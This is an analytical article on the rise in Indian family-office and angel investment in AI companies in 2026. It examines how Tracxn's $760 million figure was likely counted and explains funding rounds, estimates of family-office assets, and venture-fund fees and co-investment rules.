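# Indian family offices and the rise in their AI investments in 2026

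## The October 2026 report and the investors it describes

A family office is a private organisation that manages and invests the wealth of one or more families. Indian business families traditionally kept their money in the family business, listed shares, fixed deposits, property and gold. Some now also buy shares in technology startups, including those that build or sell artificial intelligence. The largest Indian family office, Premji Invest, invests money that Azim Premji made from the IT services company Wipro.

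On 16 October 2026, Bloomberg's Advait Palepu reported that Indian family offices and angel investors (individuals who invest their own money in young companies) had put about $760 million into AI companies so far in 2026, nearly 50% more than the year before. The deal data came from Tracxn, which keeps a database of startups and their investors.

### What Bloomberg reported

Palepu argues that Indian AI companies are short of money and that this leaves room for rich families to invest. As evidence of the shortage, he cites Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, which puts private AI investment between 2013 and 2025 at more than $15 billion in India, nearly $132 billion in China and $757 billion in the United States. The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission is worth about $1.1 billion, but that money goes mainly to computing capacity, datasets, national AI models and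 other public infrastructure.

He named Premji Invest, Claypond Capital and QED Innovation Labs as leaders of the push. Claypond is the family office of Ranjan Pai, a hospital and education businessman, and QED belongs to the entrepreneur Kunal Shah. Riddhiman Jain, who heads investments at the wealth manager Waterfield Advisors, told him that several family offices and angel investors now want to invest directly in AI companies. Jain added that AI needs patient capital, meaning money the owner does not need back by a fixed date, and that such capital is scarce.

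Business Standard and NDTV both carried Palepu's text, but neither copy includes the $760 million figure. It appears in Business Today, whose staff rewrote the story and added a table. The table lists the figure as "Indian family office and angel investor funding in AI in 2026" and gives the increase in the next row. The figure was most likely in a chart that the news feed dropped (NDTV published its copy automatically). If so, the feed also dropped any note on which companies and investments Tracxn had included.

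The $760 million combines investments by family offices and angel investors, so only part of it came from billionaires' offices. It covers 2026 only up to the time of the report, when two and a half months of the year remained. The $15 billion and $757 billion are thirteen-year totals, so they are not directly comparable with the $760 million.

The growth rate is also ambiguous. An increase of nearly 50% implies a little over $500 million in the earlier period, but Business Today's table doesn't show whether that period is all of 2025 or only the same months of it. If it is the whole year, the growth is faster than the percentage suggests.

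### Family offices

Jai Rupani, who runs the family office of Dinesh Hinduja, told BQ Prime in an undated interview that family offices usually follow "a liquidity event", such as the sale of a business, which leaves a family with a large amount of cash. The owner then hires a few investment, tax and legal people to manage it. Rupani said a family in India needs about $100 million for an office to be practical. With that much, a team of four or five costs roughly 1% of the money a year. The office is usually a limited liability partnership, though some are private companies, and families that want to lend money need a finance company licence.

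Some families start from an existing business they do not want to sell. The family behind the property developer Sattva Group formalised its office in 2019, after Adrija Agarwal came home from jobs at Bain and Blackstone and she and her brother began investing outside real estate. CNA's *Why India’s wealthy families are betting on startups* reports that the office has invested more than $100 million so far in private and listed companies.

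Indian family offices do more than invest. Campden Wealth's *The Family Wealth Report 2018* (2018) surveyed 78 Indian families, each with at least $30 million. They most often used their offices for investment management (69%), followed by support for new family businesses (63%) and tax and legal advice (57%). Some 44% used the office for counselling or managing relations within the family, and 24% for concierge services or security.

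A single family office works for one family, which employs the staff and makes the decisions. A multi-family office serves several families, who share the cost of its staff. According to PwC's *Indian family offices*, single family offices that invest in startups often have their own specialists, while a multi-family office finds opportunities for its member families or sets up a fund for a select group of them.

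Some families use an intermediate arrangement, in which employees of their main business also look after their private wealth. This was the most common arrangement in Campden Wealth's survey, used by 22% of the families, compared with 19% that had a separate single family office and 8% that used a multi-family office. It makes family offices harder to count, because a finance director who also manages the owner's share portfolio may or may not qualify as one.

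### Angel investors

An angel investor doesn't need an office. *Who are India's top angel investors* (Agarwal, 2025) describes angels as wealthy individuals who buy stakes in companies at the very beginning, usually for $25,000 to $100,000 at a time, and who rely more on their own judgement than on a formal process. Many also advise the founders. A venture capital fund invests money pooled from other people, usually comes in at a later stage, and invests millions of dollars.

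Angels and family offices are hard to tell apart in practice. Agarwal lists Kunal Shah first among India's angels, with investments in more than 287 startups. Palepu lists Shah's QED Innovation Labs between two family offices, as one of the investors leading the push into AI. A database has to classify each of his investments as one or the other. Bloomberg's combined total avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how much came from families with professional staff and how much from individuals.

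### How a funding round works

Young companies raise money in funding rounds, in which they create new shares and sell them, usually to several investors. The earliest is the seed round. Later rounds, called series A, series B, series C and so on, tend to be larger because by then the company has customers and a more settled business.

An invented example shows the four quantities that news reports tend to confuse. Suppose a company's founders and staff own all 8 million of its shares. The company then sells 2 million new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price of $10 each.

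| Investor | Cheque | New shares | Stake after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture fund that leads the round | $14 million | 1,400,000 | 14% |
| Another venture fund | $4 million | 400,000 | 4% |
| Family office | $1.5 million | 150,000 | 1.5% |
| Five angel investors together | $0.5 million | 50,000 | 0.5% |
| **All investors** | **$20 million** | **2,000,000** | **20%** |

The round total is $20 million. The family office's cheque is the $1.5 million of this that it paid itself. Its stake is the fraction of the company it now owns, which is 150,000 of 10 million shares, or 1.5%. The valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the total number of shares, new and old, which is $100 million.

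Palepu's story gives the total size of the funding rounds that two family offices joined, but not how much each office invested. Premji Invest took part in a $27 million round for Pramaana Labs, which works on verifying AI. Claypond Capital took part in a $40 million round for the content company Flam and a $130 million round for Emergent, whose software writes code from plain-language instructions. The three rounds total $197 million, and the two offices' share could be a small part of that. A newspaper could truthfully write that a family office had backed a company in a $20 million round even if the office put in only $1.5 million, or 7.5%. Rupani's rule of thumb is that an office with $100 million invests about $1 million per deal, and one with $1 billion invests about $15 million.

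The $760 million could likewise be a sum of the investors' own cheques or of the full rounds they joined. If it includes only their cheques, family offices probably supplied most of it, since even a thousand angel cheques of $100,000 would come to only $100 million. If it includes full rounds, a good deal of it is other investors' money, and one angel's $50,000 could add a whole $20 million round to the total.

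A valuation also differs from the cash a company raises. In the example, investors paid $20 million for a fifth of the shares, and the $100 million valuation applies that price to all of them. A unicorn is a private company valued at $1 billion or more, so an investor who pays $50 million for a 5% stake is enough to make one. Palepu counted at least six Indian AI companies that had passed $1 billion. One of them is Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds AI models for 22 Indian languages. It raised $345 million in 2026, which valued it at $1.5 billion.

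### How many family offices India has, and how much they manage

Nearly every article on the subject says India had 45 family offices in 2018 and about 300 in 2024. IBEF's *Family offices in India rise from 45 to 300 in 6 years* (2024) presents this as nearly sevenfold growth and credits the consultancy PwC. But the PwC paper *Creating holistic value for family businesses* (Shah and Kumaar, 2024) took the count from an article in the startup publication Inc42, not from a PwC census. *The evolution of family offices in India* (Shah and Kumaar, 2025) repeated the count, citing the 2024 paper.

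The starting figure of 45 probably comes from Campden Wealth, which estimated that India had 40 to 45 "formal family office structures" in 2018. The later figure seems to count something broader. Inc42's *Decoding Family Offices Landscape In India* gives a figure of "300-plus family offices", taken from one of Inc42's own reports. According to its methodology, Inc42's family office tracker includes any office that has invested directly in at least one Indian startup, which is a different test from having a formal structure. Varghese (2024), in *Indian family offices change startup bets after funding peaked in 2021*, found a lower number in Tracxn's records for the same year, 201 single family offices that fund startups.

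Rupani's estimate may reconcile these figures. He thought that there might be fewer than 100 organised groups calling themselves family offices, and that the true figure was nearer 300 if business owners in smaller cities were included. If he is right, the number of formal offices has roughly doubled since 2018, and most of the remaining increase comes from a wider definition. The number has certainly grown, but the evidence does not support a sevenfold increase.

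The estimates of their assets are further apart. Mint's *The new money backing India's deeptech startups* (2026) gives $30–35 billion and attributes it to PwC's November 2025 report, which gives the number of offices but not their total assets. IBEF had already used a figure of about $30 billion in September 2024, and Business Today (2026) took "more than $30 billion" from a report by The Economic Times and the research firm 1Lattice. The earliest basis for the $30 billion figure may be Rupani's interview, in which he multiplied his estimate of 300 offices by an average of $100 million each. Both numbers are guesses, though sensible ones from someone who knows the business.

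The Swiss bank Julius Baer and the accounting firm EY gave a much smaller estimate. EY's August press release, *Indian family office assets projected to grow 1.5x* (2026), puts the assets of Indian family offices at about ₹70,000 crore in 2024 (a crore is ten million). Entrepreneur India's *Indian Family-Office Assets Forecast to Reach 1.5 Times 2024 Level* (2026) converts this to $7.31 billion, though at 2024 exchange rates the sum would have been a little over $8 billion.

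Either way, ₹70,000 crore is less than the assets of one Indian family office, Premji Invest. Bloomberg reported in April 2024 that Premji Invest managed over $10 billion, in a story that Mint ran as *Tech Tycoon’s Family Office Bets on AI to Prop $10 Billion Fund*. The ₹70,000 crore figure therefore either excludes Premji Invest or is too low.

On its website, Julius Baer attributes the ₹70,000 crore to "mid-sized and large" family offices, a qualifier that EY's press release omits and that may help explain the gap. The phrase resembles one in a 2024 report by the fund manager Sundaram Alternates, to which the Julius Baer–EY playbook links. According to Oberoi (2024), in *Sundaram Alternates sees 14% CAGR growth for family offices*, that report projected that the assets of "mid- to large-sized" offices would grow 14% a year, or 1.5 times in three years. Julius Baer and EY project the same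 growth, so their base figure may also come from that report.

The qualifier does not solve the puzzle, because leaving out small offices should remove little money, and leaving out the largest would contradict the word "large". Perhaps the compilers excluded Premji Invest because of its legal form. According to Business Standard's *Azim Premji puts $1.5 billion into venture firm to back AI, hardware* (2026), the firm's only backer is an endowment, and its returns help pay for the Azim Premji Foundation's charitable work. This explanation is conjecture, because neither Julius Baer's summary nor EY's press release defines "mid-sized", sets a threshold or lists the offices behind the total.

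The average office in Campden Wealth's survey managed $318 million in 2018. If all 45 offices that year were of similar size, they would have held about $14 billion, nearly twice the Julius Baer–EY figure for 2024. This is weak evidence for the larger estimate, because the families who answered may have been richer than most.

Even $30 billion is a small part of what these families own. EY's *How Indian family offices have become a force in private capital markets* puts the wealth of India's roughly 200 billionaires at about $1 trillion. Much of a rich family's fortune is held outside its family office. In Campden Wealth's survey, the average family had 42% of its wealth in the operating business and another 31% in real estate.

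The $760 million of AI investment is about 2.5% of assets if they total $30 billion, and about 10% if they total ₹70,000 crore. Neither percentage is reliable, because the $760 million includes money from angel investors, which is in neither asset estimate. It also probably includes money from Premji Invest, whose full assets cannot be in the ₹70,000 crore estimate.

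## What the $760 million figure counts

The $760 million is most likely the combined size of the AI funding rounds that Indian family offices and angel investors joined, including other investors' money. If so, the families and angels invested much less than $760 million themselves. This is an inference from how Tracxn stores its data and from its other totals.

The $760 million figure counts Indian investors' funding for AI companies "both in India and overseas", according to Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026), which gives the fullest description of it.

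### How a deal tracker produces a total

Tracxn records investments by funding round. Its database holds more than 1.5 million rounds, according to its customer help page, *Funding Rounds Overview*. Each entry gives the company, the date and name of the round, the amount raised, the location and the participating investors. For the invented $20 million round described earlier, the entry would show the $20 million total and the names of the two venture funds, the family office and the five angels. The help page lists no field for how much each investor put in.

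Tracxn also classifies the companies. According to the prospectus for its 2022 share listing, its analysts maintained a tree of almost 50,000 categories, grouped into about 2,000 sectors. The analysts and Tracxn's software placed each company in one or more categories, so a maker of cooking robots could count as robotics, consumer technology and AI.

Someone must then decide which investors are family offices or angels, and which of those are Indian. An Indian-born angel who lives in California might count as Indian or American.

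Using the tags, an analyst would select AI companies anywhere in the world, keep the 2026 rounds that had at least one Indian family office or angel, and add up the amounts. Each entry records the amount invested by everyone in the round, so this simple method produces the combined size of the rounds.

Some smaller choices also affect the total. Tracxn's records include bank loans, venture debt, government grants and money that companies raise after listing on a stock exchange, so the analyst has to decide whether to keep only sales of shares. A round of undisclosed size adds nothing. A round with both a family office and an angel should count once, but adding separate totals for each type of investor would count it twice.

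Tracxn could estimate individual cheques from its shareholding data. Its *Q1 FY27 Investor Presentation* (2026) reports that the company has shareholding tables for more than 1.7 million companies in over 15 countries, with near-complete coverage in India. A family office's cheque is the number of shares it gained in a round multiplied by the share price. But an analyst would have to calculate this company by company, and a family that invested through a pooled vehicle would appear under the vehicle's name. Tracxn presents the shareholding tables as a separate product from its funding data, and nothing in the presentation suggests that it uses them to calculate totals by investor type.

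### Evidence that the total adds up whole rounds

The best evidence is a closely related Tracxn figure. Mint reported that single family offices had invested $215.6 million in Indian deep tech (companies built on difficult science or engineering, such as rockets, chips and AI) in 2026 by 27 July. It also reported Tracxn's average investment for the same period, $43.1 million. Dividing the total by the average gives five investments.

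Mint named three recent deep-tech rounds with family offices among the investors:

| Company | Month in 2026 | Family investor named | Round total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellatrix Aerospace | March | Hero Investment Office | $20 million |
| Skyroot Aerospace | May | Shanghvi Family Office | $60 million |
| Emergent | July | Ranjan Pai's family office | $130 million |
| **All three** | | | **$210 million** |

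The total fits almost exactly if Tracxn counts the full value of these three rounds, which account for $210 million of the $215.6 million and leave $5.6 million for two small rounds. If Tracxn counts only the money family offices put in, the numbers are very hard to reconcile, because family offices plainly did not pay the whole $210 million. In Emergent's round, for example, the venture firm Creaegis was the lead investor, Pai's Claypond Capital and Sentinel Global were co-leads, and Khosla Ventures, SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Lightspeed and Y Combinator also took part (Emergent, 2026). Even if family offices paid a generous $70 million across the three rounds, the other two investments would have to supply about $145 million. A round of that size, with a family office paying most of it, would have been the obvious example for Mint to name.

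Bloomberg's story also includes Emergent's round, so the round is presumably part of the $760 million. If Tracxn counted the full $130 million in its July total for family offices, it probably did the same in its October total, rather than counting only Claypond's cheque.

The average of $43.1 million is also far above the investment sizes that people in the business describe. Sanjeev Rajput, who runs an investment banking advisory firm, told Mint that family offices once invested ₹3–5 crore in a deep-tech company and would now invest five, eight or possibly ten times as much. Ten times the upper figure is ₹50 crore, or a little over $5 million. Rishabh Mariwala, whose firm Sharrp Ventures manages money for the family behind the consumer goods company Marico, told Inc42 that the firm had invested between $1 million and $2 million in each of 23 companies. Both accounts leave room for a few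 very large investments, but too few to produce an average of $43.1 million.

Tracxn's totals for other kinds of investor also suggest that it counts whole rounds rather than each investor's share. Its figures for funding of Indian startups in 2025, quoted by CNA, were $6.71 billion for Indian venture capital firms and $7.62 billion for global ones. Together they come to $14.33 billion, but Tracxn's total for all investors that year was about $10.5 billion. The sum can exceed the total if a round with one Indian fund and one foreign fund counts in full for both. The gap is larger in 2021, when the same two groups add up to $65.4 billion. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy whose market study Tracxn commissioned for its prospectus, put all venture funding in India that year at close to $40 billion. The totals may differ somewhat in which companies they cover, but that is unlikely to explain a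 gap of $25 billion.

Lists of individual investors also put the size of a whole round beside one investor's name. Agarwal profiled India's leading angels using data compiled from Tracxn and gave an amount for each recent investment. Presentations.AI appears with "$3 million, Seed" under both Kunal Shah and the Paytm founder Vijay Shekhar Sharma. The two men are much more likely to have joined one $3 million round than to have each invested exactly $3 million. The Flipkart co-founder Binny Bansal has $8 million beside Posha, a kitchen robotics company. Entrepreneur India's *AI Kitchen Robotics Startup Posha Raises USD 8 Mn Series A* shows that $8 million was the entire round. The venture firm Accel led it, and at least two other funds and three other angels joined.

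Readers of lists like this can easily mistake the total raised in a funding round for one investor's cheque. Agarwal writes that Ramakant Sharma, co-founder of the interior design company Livspace, "invested $5 million" in Rabitat's series A. That would be at least 50 times the usual angel investor's cheque, by her own figures.

Varghese found in Tracxn's data that Indian single family offices invested $7.8 billion in startups in 2021. This older total is hard to believe as a sum of the offices' own cheques. It averages nearly $39 million for each of the 201 such offices that Tracxn listed in 2024. It is also about a quarter of the larger estimate of what all Indian family offices managed in 2024 ($30 billion), and almost all of EY's estimate for that year (₹70,000 crore). Families that also held property, gold and listed shares could not have put that much into startups in a year. Only 3.4%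 of the $7.8 billion was in rounds from seed to series C, so nearly all of it came from large late rounds, in which a family office is usually one small investor among several big ones.

A comparison with the whole Indian AI market also suggests, though less conclusively, that the figure adds up round totals rather than investors' individual cheques. If $760 million is an increase of 50%, the earlier figure was about $507 million. Tracxn counted $643 million for all Indian AI startups in 2025. If both figures cover the full year and the same companies, and the $507 million is a sum of cheques, family offices and angels supplied 79% of the money Indian AI startups raised. That would leave very little for venture funds, which lead most rounds. If the $507 million is a sum of round totals, 79% is believable, since it means only that most of the money was in rounds with at least one angel or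 family office. The comparison is inexact because the $507 million includes companies abroad and the $643 million does not.

### Could the money be large cheques abroad?

The total includes foreign companies, so the $760 million could instead be the sum of the cheques the offices actually wrote, if a few very rich offices made large investments in American AI companies.

Premji Invest is rich enough to account for most of the $760 million by itself. Jai Rupani's rule of thumb is that an office invests 1% to 1.5% of its money in each deal, or $100–150 million for an office with $10 billion. Six or seven deals of that size would make up nearly the whole total. Palepu calls Premji Invest the biggest Indian family office investing in AI worldwide, and its holdings include the American data company Databricks.

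The $760 million figure can be a total of whole funding rounds only if Tracxn recorded no Indian family office or angel in any very large foreign AI round between January and mid-October. The largest American AI companies raise billions of dollars at a time, so counting just one of those rounds whole would have pushed the 2026 total well above $760 million, even if the Indian investment in it was small.

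Rich Indians often invest in the best-known American companies by buying existing shares or joining an offshore pool with other investors, as Mint's *How India’s elite pooling in millions* describes. A purchase of existing shares is not a funding round, and a pool usually appears under its manager's name. Premji Invest, however, can invest directly, and a single direct investment in a giant round would be an exception to this pattern.

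The large-cheque explanation also doesn't account for the deep-tech figures, which cover Indian companies such as Skyroot and Bellatrix and almost exactly match the sum of full funding rounds. Unless Tracxn used a different method for Bloomberg, the $760 million is also a sum of full rounds. Tracxn's record of the query would show which method it used.

Whichever method Tracxn used, the figure leaves out part of what families invest in AI. According to Mint's *Indian family offices have a new favourite*, family offices have been putting more money into venture funds that back young startups, mostly $2–8 million per fund. When one of those funds buys shares in an AI company, Tracxn records the fund as the investor. The family's money counts towards the $760 million only if another Indian family office or angel joined the same round.

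### How much of the total is family money

The three rounds that Bloomberg named show how large the difference could be. If Tracxn counted their full value, they account for $197 million, or 26%, of the $760 million.

Suppose the family offices paid a tenth of each round. That share is hypothetical, but it matches what the family office and the angels together paid in the earlier example.

| Round | Round total | Family offices' cheques at an invented 10% | Paid by other investors |
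|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | $130 million | $13 million | $117 million |
| Flam | $40 million | $4 million | $36 million |
| Pramaana Labs | $27 million | $2.7 million | $24.3 million |
| **All three** | **$197 million** | **$19.7 million** | **$177.3 million** |

On this assumption, the offices would have put $19.7 million of their own money into the three rounds. If Indian family offices and angels also supplied a tenth of the money in the other rounds, they would have invested about $76 million in AI by mid-October.

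The true share will vary widely from round to round. Claypond co-led Emergent's round, and a co-lead usually invests more than an ordinary participant, so a tenth may be too low there. Where a single angel is the only such investor in a round, the share could be well under 1%.

### The increase of nearly 50%

Business Today calls the increase "year-on-year", which for an unfinished year normally means a comparison with the same months of the previous year. Tracxn follows this convention in its report on Indian technology funding in the first half of 2026. *India tech funding rises 12% to $7.2 bn in H1 2026* (Srivastav, 2026) summarises that report, and the 12% is an increase over the first half of 2025. Bloomberg's figure is therefore also more likely to be a comparison with the same months of 2025.

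If the $507 million instead covers all of 2025, the 2026 total had already exceeded it with eleven weeks left in the year. At the same pace, 2026 would end at about $960 million, an increase of about 90%.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Remains a Magnet for Capital Even as Indian Investors Turn Cautious* quotes Tracxn data in which Indian AI startups had raised $616 million in 2025 up to October. If the $507 million covers only January to mid-October, it would be 82% of that total, which makes the market comparison slightly starker.

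One large round can also account for much of the growth. If the figure counts whole rounds, Emergent's $130 million is about half of the $253 million increase from $507 million to $760 million. Without Emergent, the total would be $630 million and the increase about 24%. Sarvam's $345 million round could matter even more. If even one angel whom Tracxn labels as Indian took part, the total includes the whole round, and the remaining rounds come to $415 million, 18% less than the previous year's total.

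Neysa, an AI company, raised $600 million in the first half of 2026. If Tracxn counts whole rounds and its $760 million total includes the three rounds in Bloomberg's story, the total cannot also include Neysa's funding, because together they would come to $797 million. If Tracxn had found one Indian angel among Neysa's investors, this method would have added the full $600 million, and Bloomberg could have reported that family and angel funding had more than doubled.

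Concentration of this kind is now common in Indian startup funding. Srivastav reports that the number of rounds fell 43% in the first half of 2026, to 652, while the money raised increased. Three rounds, including Neysa's, supplied 31% of that money. When a total comes from fewer, larger rounds, it depends more on whether a family office or angel joined the biggest ones.

The comparison year, 2025, may also have been weak. Agarwal cites a count of the 200 largest rounds with angel investors since 2019, which included 28 from 2024 but only eight from a little over the first half of 2025. If the rest of 2025 was similar, a modest number of large angel-backed rounds in 2026 would have produced a big percentage increase.

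Large rounds seem to have lifted total Indian AI funding by more than 50%. Neysa, Sarvam, Emergent, Flam and Pramaana Labs together raised $1.14 billion in 2026, already 78% more than the $643 million that Tracxn recorded for all Indian AI startups in 2025. If Tracxn classes all five as Indian AI companies, funding in rounds that family offices and angels joined grew more slowly than the market. Bloomberg's figures are therefore compatible with a fall in those rounds' share of Indian AI funding.

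Classification can change these numbers a great deal. Emergent issued its announcement from both San Francisco and Bengaluru, so a database could place it in either country, and it could list Neysa under AI or computing infrastructure. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East cites Tracxn's count of about 1,420 Indian AI companies, which have raised $4.93 billion over their lifetimes, while Stanford's AI Index, which uses its own definition, reports more than $15 billion for India. Tracxn's two figures for 2025 are also hard to reconcile. If the $616 million up to October and the $643 million for the year used the same filters, Indian AI companies raised only $27 million in the last months of 2025.

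Tracxn applies its AI label to companies, not individual funding rounds. When an older software company starts selling an AI product and Tracxn reclassifies it, all its past rounds may become AI rounds. This distorts the growth figure little if Bloomberg pulled the totals for both years on the same day, because the change affects both. It would exaggerate the growth if Bloomberg compared a new total with one that Tracxn had calculated a year earlier.

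Better data coverage could also exaggerate the rise. Tracxn told its shareholders in August 2026 that its records of American funding transactions, including grants and loans, had grown about four and a half times in a year, to more than 1.4 million. The $760 million includes American companies, so comparing it with a total compiled before the expansion would count newly recorded deals as new investment.

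### Other counts of family investment

Several other series track what Indian family offices put into startups. They differ in which investors and companies they include:

| Source of the data | What it covers | Earlier years | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracxn, in Varghese | Single family offices, all startups | $7.8 billion (2021), $0.8 billion (2023) | About $200 million (2024, to late June) |
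| Tracxn, in CNA | Family offices, Indian startups | $876.7 million (2023), $1.62 billion (2024) | $1.48 billion (2025) |
| Venture Intelligence, in Mint | Family offices, startups | $654 million (2020) | About $1.8 billion (2025) |
| Tracxn, in Mint | Single family offices, deep tech | $15.3 million (2020), $467.1 million (2025) | $215.6 million (2026, to 27 July) |
| Tracxn, in Business Today | Family offices and angels, AI companies anywhere | About $507 million (2025, implied) | $760 million (2026, to mid-October) |

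The $507 million figure includes angels and foreign companies, which the $1.48 billion figure excludes, so the ratio between them, about a third, is not the share of family-office startup money that went to AI in 2025.

Funding by single family offices boomed in 2021, collapsed and then partly recovered. Varghese reports that it fell nearly 90% between 2021 and 2023, to below its 2019 level, while startup funding from all investors fell by less than 60%. Most of the collapse was in late rounds. Rounds up to series C made up 3.4% of the 2021 total, or about $265 million. In 2024 they made up 83.5% of about $200 million, or $167 million in less than six months. At that rate, the early rounds that family offices joined would have raised more in 2024 than in 2021. Family offices may mainly have stopped joining very large rounds, rather than abandoned startups.

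The two Tracxn series for 2024 look inconsistent. Varghese gives about $200 million through late June, while CNA gives $1.62 billion for the full year. CNA's series may include multi-family offices, and Tracxn adds some rounds to its database late. A few big rounds in the second half would also explain the gap, if Tracxn counts the full value of each round and not just the family offices' share.

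The increase between 2023 and 2024 is better supported. *Family offices, CVCs clinch a bigger deal slice* (Das Gupta, 2025) reported a count by the consultancy Bain and an Indian venture capital association. Family offices and corporate venture arms (funds that companies set up to invest in startups) did 15% of 880 deals in 2023 and a fifth of 1,270 deals in 2024, an increase of 92%, from about 132 deals to 254. Tracxn's dollar total for family offices rose 85% over the same period. A deal count doesn't depend on how much each investor paid, so the agreement between the two measures suggests that families did become more active, though the corporate funds may account for part of the rise.

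Venture Intelligence, a rival Indian deal tracker, puts the 2025 total about a fifth higher than Tracxn does. A gap of that size is unsurprising because the two databases include different deals and may classify different investors as family offices.

The deep-tech figures seem to contradict Bloomberg's story. Single family offices had put $215.6 million into deep tech by 27 July 2026, an annual rate of about $378 million, which is 19% less than in 2025. Suraj Malik, whose firm advises business families, told Mint that the lower figure was probably a temporary fluctuation. He could well be right, given how few deals are involved. Emergent's round made up 60% of the total and came only ten days before the count ended. A count at the start of July would have shown about $86 million and implied a much deeper fall.

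The AI and deep-tech figures can also move in opposite directions and both be correct, because they count different investments. The deep-tech figure includes rockets and chips, which are not in the AI total. The AI total includes investments by angels, in foreign companies, and in ordinary software businesses that use AI, most of which would not qualify as deep tech. It also covers eleven more weeks, so it includes Flam's $40 million from September.

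## How wealthy families invest in Indian AI companies, and why more do

A wealthy family can invest in an Indian AI company through a venture fund, alongside one or on its own. The routes differ mainly in how much of the work the family does itself rather than paying others to do it. Many families use more than one route. Claypond Capital, for example, co-led Emergent's round and was also looking at early-stage venture funds in October 2025, according to Mint.

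### Committing money to a venture fund

Most Indian venture funds are alternative investment funds (AIFs), privately pooled funds that register with SEBI, the securities regulator. A family commits a sum at the start and pays it in when the manager asks. The manager finds the companies, checks them, negotiates the price and decides when to sell. Pradyumna Nag, founder of the Bengaluru firm Prequate Advisory, told NDTV Profit that the family has no say in how the fund divides its money unless it has a vote on the fund's investment committee.

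In return, the family gets units in the fund, not shares in the AI company. The units entitle the family to part of the fund's proceeds after the manager's fees, in proportion to the amount it committed.

The *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Alternative Investment Funds) Regulations, 2012* limit what managers can do with investors' money. Funds that back startups (Categories I and II) must run for a fixed period of at least three years, which investors holding two-thirds of the units by value can extend by up to two years. A fund may put at most 25% of its money into one company, so each family's money goes into at least four. The manager or sponsor must also invest 2.5% of the fund or ₹5 crore (about $520,000), whichever is lower. In a ₹1,000 crore fund, ₹5 crore is 0.5%, so the manager of a large fund may have little of its own money at risk.

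The ordinary minimum investment is ₹1 crore (about $104,000), which a family with its own office can easily meet. Very rich investors can also join a "large value fund", which can put up to half its money into a single company. SEBI cut the minimum investment in these funds from ₹70 crore to ₹25 crore per investor in November 2025 (AZB & Partners, *Certain Amendments To AIF Regulations*, 2026).

SEBI does not endorse the funds it registers. SEBI's *Green-Channel* (2026), a circular that lets funds launch faster, requires every fund to print a warning that SEBI takes no responsibility for the claims in the fund's offer document or for the manager's ability. A family that invests through a fund therefore still has to check the manager, though it no longer has to check startups itself.

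### What the fee costs and what it buys

Venture funds usually charge "2 and 20", which means 2% a year of the money they manage plus 20% of the profits above a minimum return called the hurdle rate. The example below ignores the hurdle and assumes the 2% applies to the family's whole commitment for ten years.

| | Through a fund | Invested directly |
|---|---|---|
| Family pays in | $10 million | $10 million |
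| Yearly fees over ten years | $2 million | None |
| Money that reaches companies | $8 million | $10 million |
| Value after the investments triple | $24 million | $30 million |
| Profit on the original $10 million | $14 million | $20 million |
| Manager's 20% of the profit | $2.8 million | None |
| **Family receives** | **$21.2 million** | **$30 million** |

The fund costs the family $8.8 million. The yearly fee accounts for $6 million of this, because the family loses the $2 million it pays in fees and the $4 million that money would have earned. The 20% share of profits costs less than half as much, although it looks like the heavier charge.

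A hurdle can shrink the profit share further. Suppose the family paid in the full amount on the first day and the manager earned its 20% only on gains above 8% a year, compounded. The manager would then take no share of the first $11.6 million of profit and would receive about $0.5 million instead of $2.8 million. The yearly fee would not change.

The direct column overstates the return, because a family that invests alone has to pay its own staff. Jai Rupani estimated that running a small family office costs roughly 1% of its money a year. On $10 million, that is $1 million over the decade, which leaves $9 million to invest. The family ends up with $27 million, still $5.8 million more than it would have from the fund.

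The more doubtful assumption is that the family would earn the same return as a professional manager. If the investments it chose itself only doubled its money, it would have done slightly better in the fund, even after fees.

The fee partly pays for diversification. Suppose one startup in ten returns 30 times the investment and the other nine return nothing, so the average return is three times the investment. A family that backs five such startups has a 59% chance of losing all its money, while a fund that backs 30 has about a 4% chance. These odds are invented, and real startups often fail at the same time, but the example shows why a few direct investments are much riskier than a fund with the same average return.

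The fee also pays for checking companies, and for a manager with money and contacts when a company raises its next round. In the earlier funding-round example, the family office owned 150,000 of 10 million shares, or 1.5%. If the company later sold another 2.5 million shares, that stake would fall to 1.2%. To stay at 1.5%, the office would have to buy 37,500 of the new shares. At $40 each, four times the original price, they would cost $1.5 million, as much as its first cheque. A small office can face this situation every year or two when an AI company raises money frequently. Adrija Agarwal, whose family office invests directly, told CNA that a good venture firm is still very valuable, partly because it can supply this later money.

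### Co-investing beside a fund

A family that co-invests buys a stake in one company alongside a venture fund. The fund finds the company and does most of the vetting, and the family decides whether to join the deal.

A fund may invite investors to co-invest when a company wants more money than the fund can spare or the 25% limit allows. SEBI's *Providing flexibility to AIFs to make co-investment within the AIF structure*, a memorandum to the regulator's board, explains that managers choose whom to invite and may consider the size of the investment and how useful the investor could be. According to EY's *Indian family office playbook* (2026), families now negotiate co-investment rights when they join a fund, and the rights depend on how much they commit.

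Co-investing is cheaper than investing through the fund. Acuity Law's *Key Changes In The AIF Landscape In 2025* (2026) describes a reduced management fee and no spending on finding or checking the company. This slightly understates the cost of deals under SEBI's newest rules, the *Framework for AIFs to make co-investment within the AIF structure* (2025), which make co-investors pay their proportion of a deal's expenses and allow the manager to take a share of their profit. If a manager charged no yearly fee and took 10% of the profit (invented terms), the $10 million in the fee example would come back as $28 million.

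A fund's investors can co-invest in two ways. Since December 2021, a fund manager who is also licensed as a portfolio manager has been able to arrange for them to buy shares directly. Managers disliked the cost of the second licence, and companies disliked having many small shareholders, each with its own paperwork. On 9 September 2025, SEBI added a second method, a separate scheme that pools the co-investors' money and buys shares in one company. The company then has only one extra shareholder, and the families own units in the scheme.

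SEBI caps each family's investment in such a scheme at three times its share of the fund's own investment in the company. If a family supplied 10% of a fund's money and the fund invests $5 million in an AI company, the family's share is $500,000, so it can invest up to $1.5 million more through the scheme. A small commitment to the fund therefore limits how much the family can put into the fund's best company.

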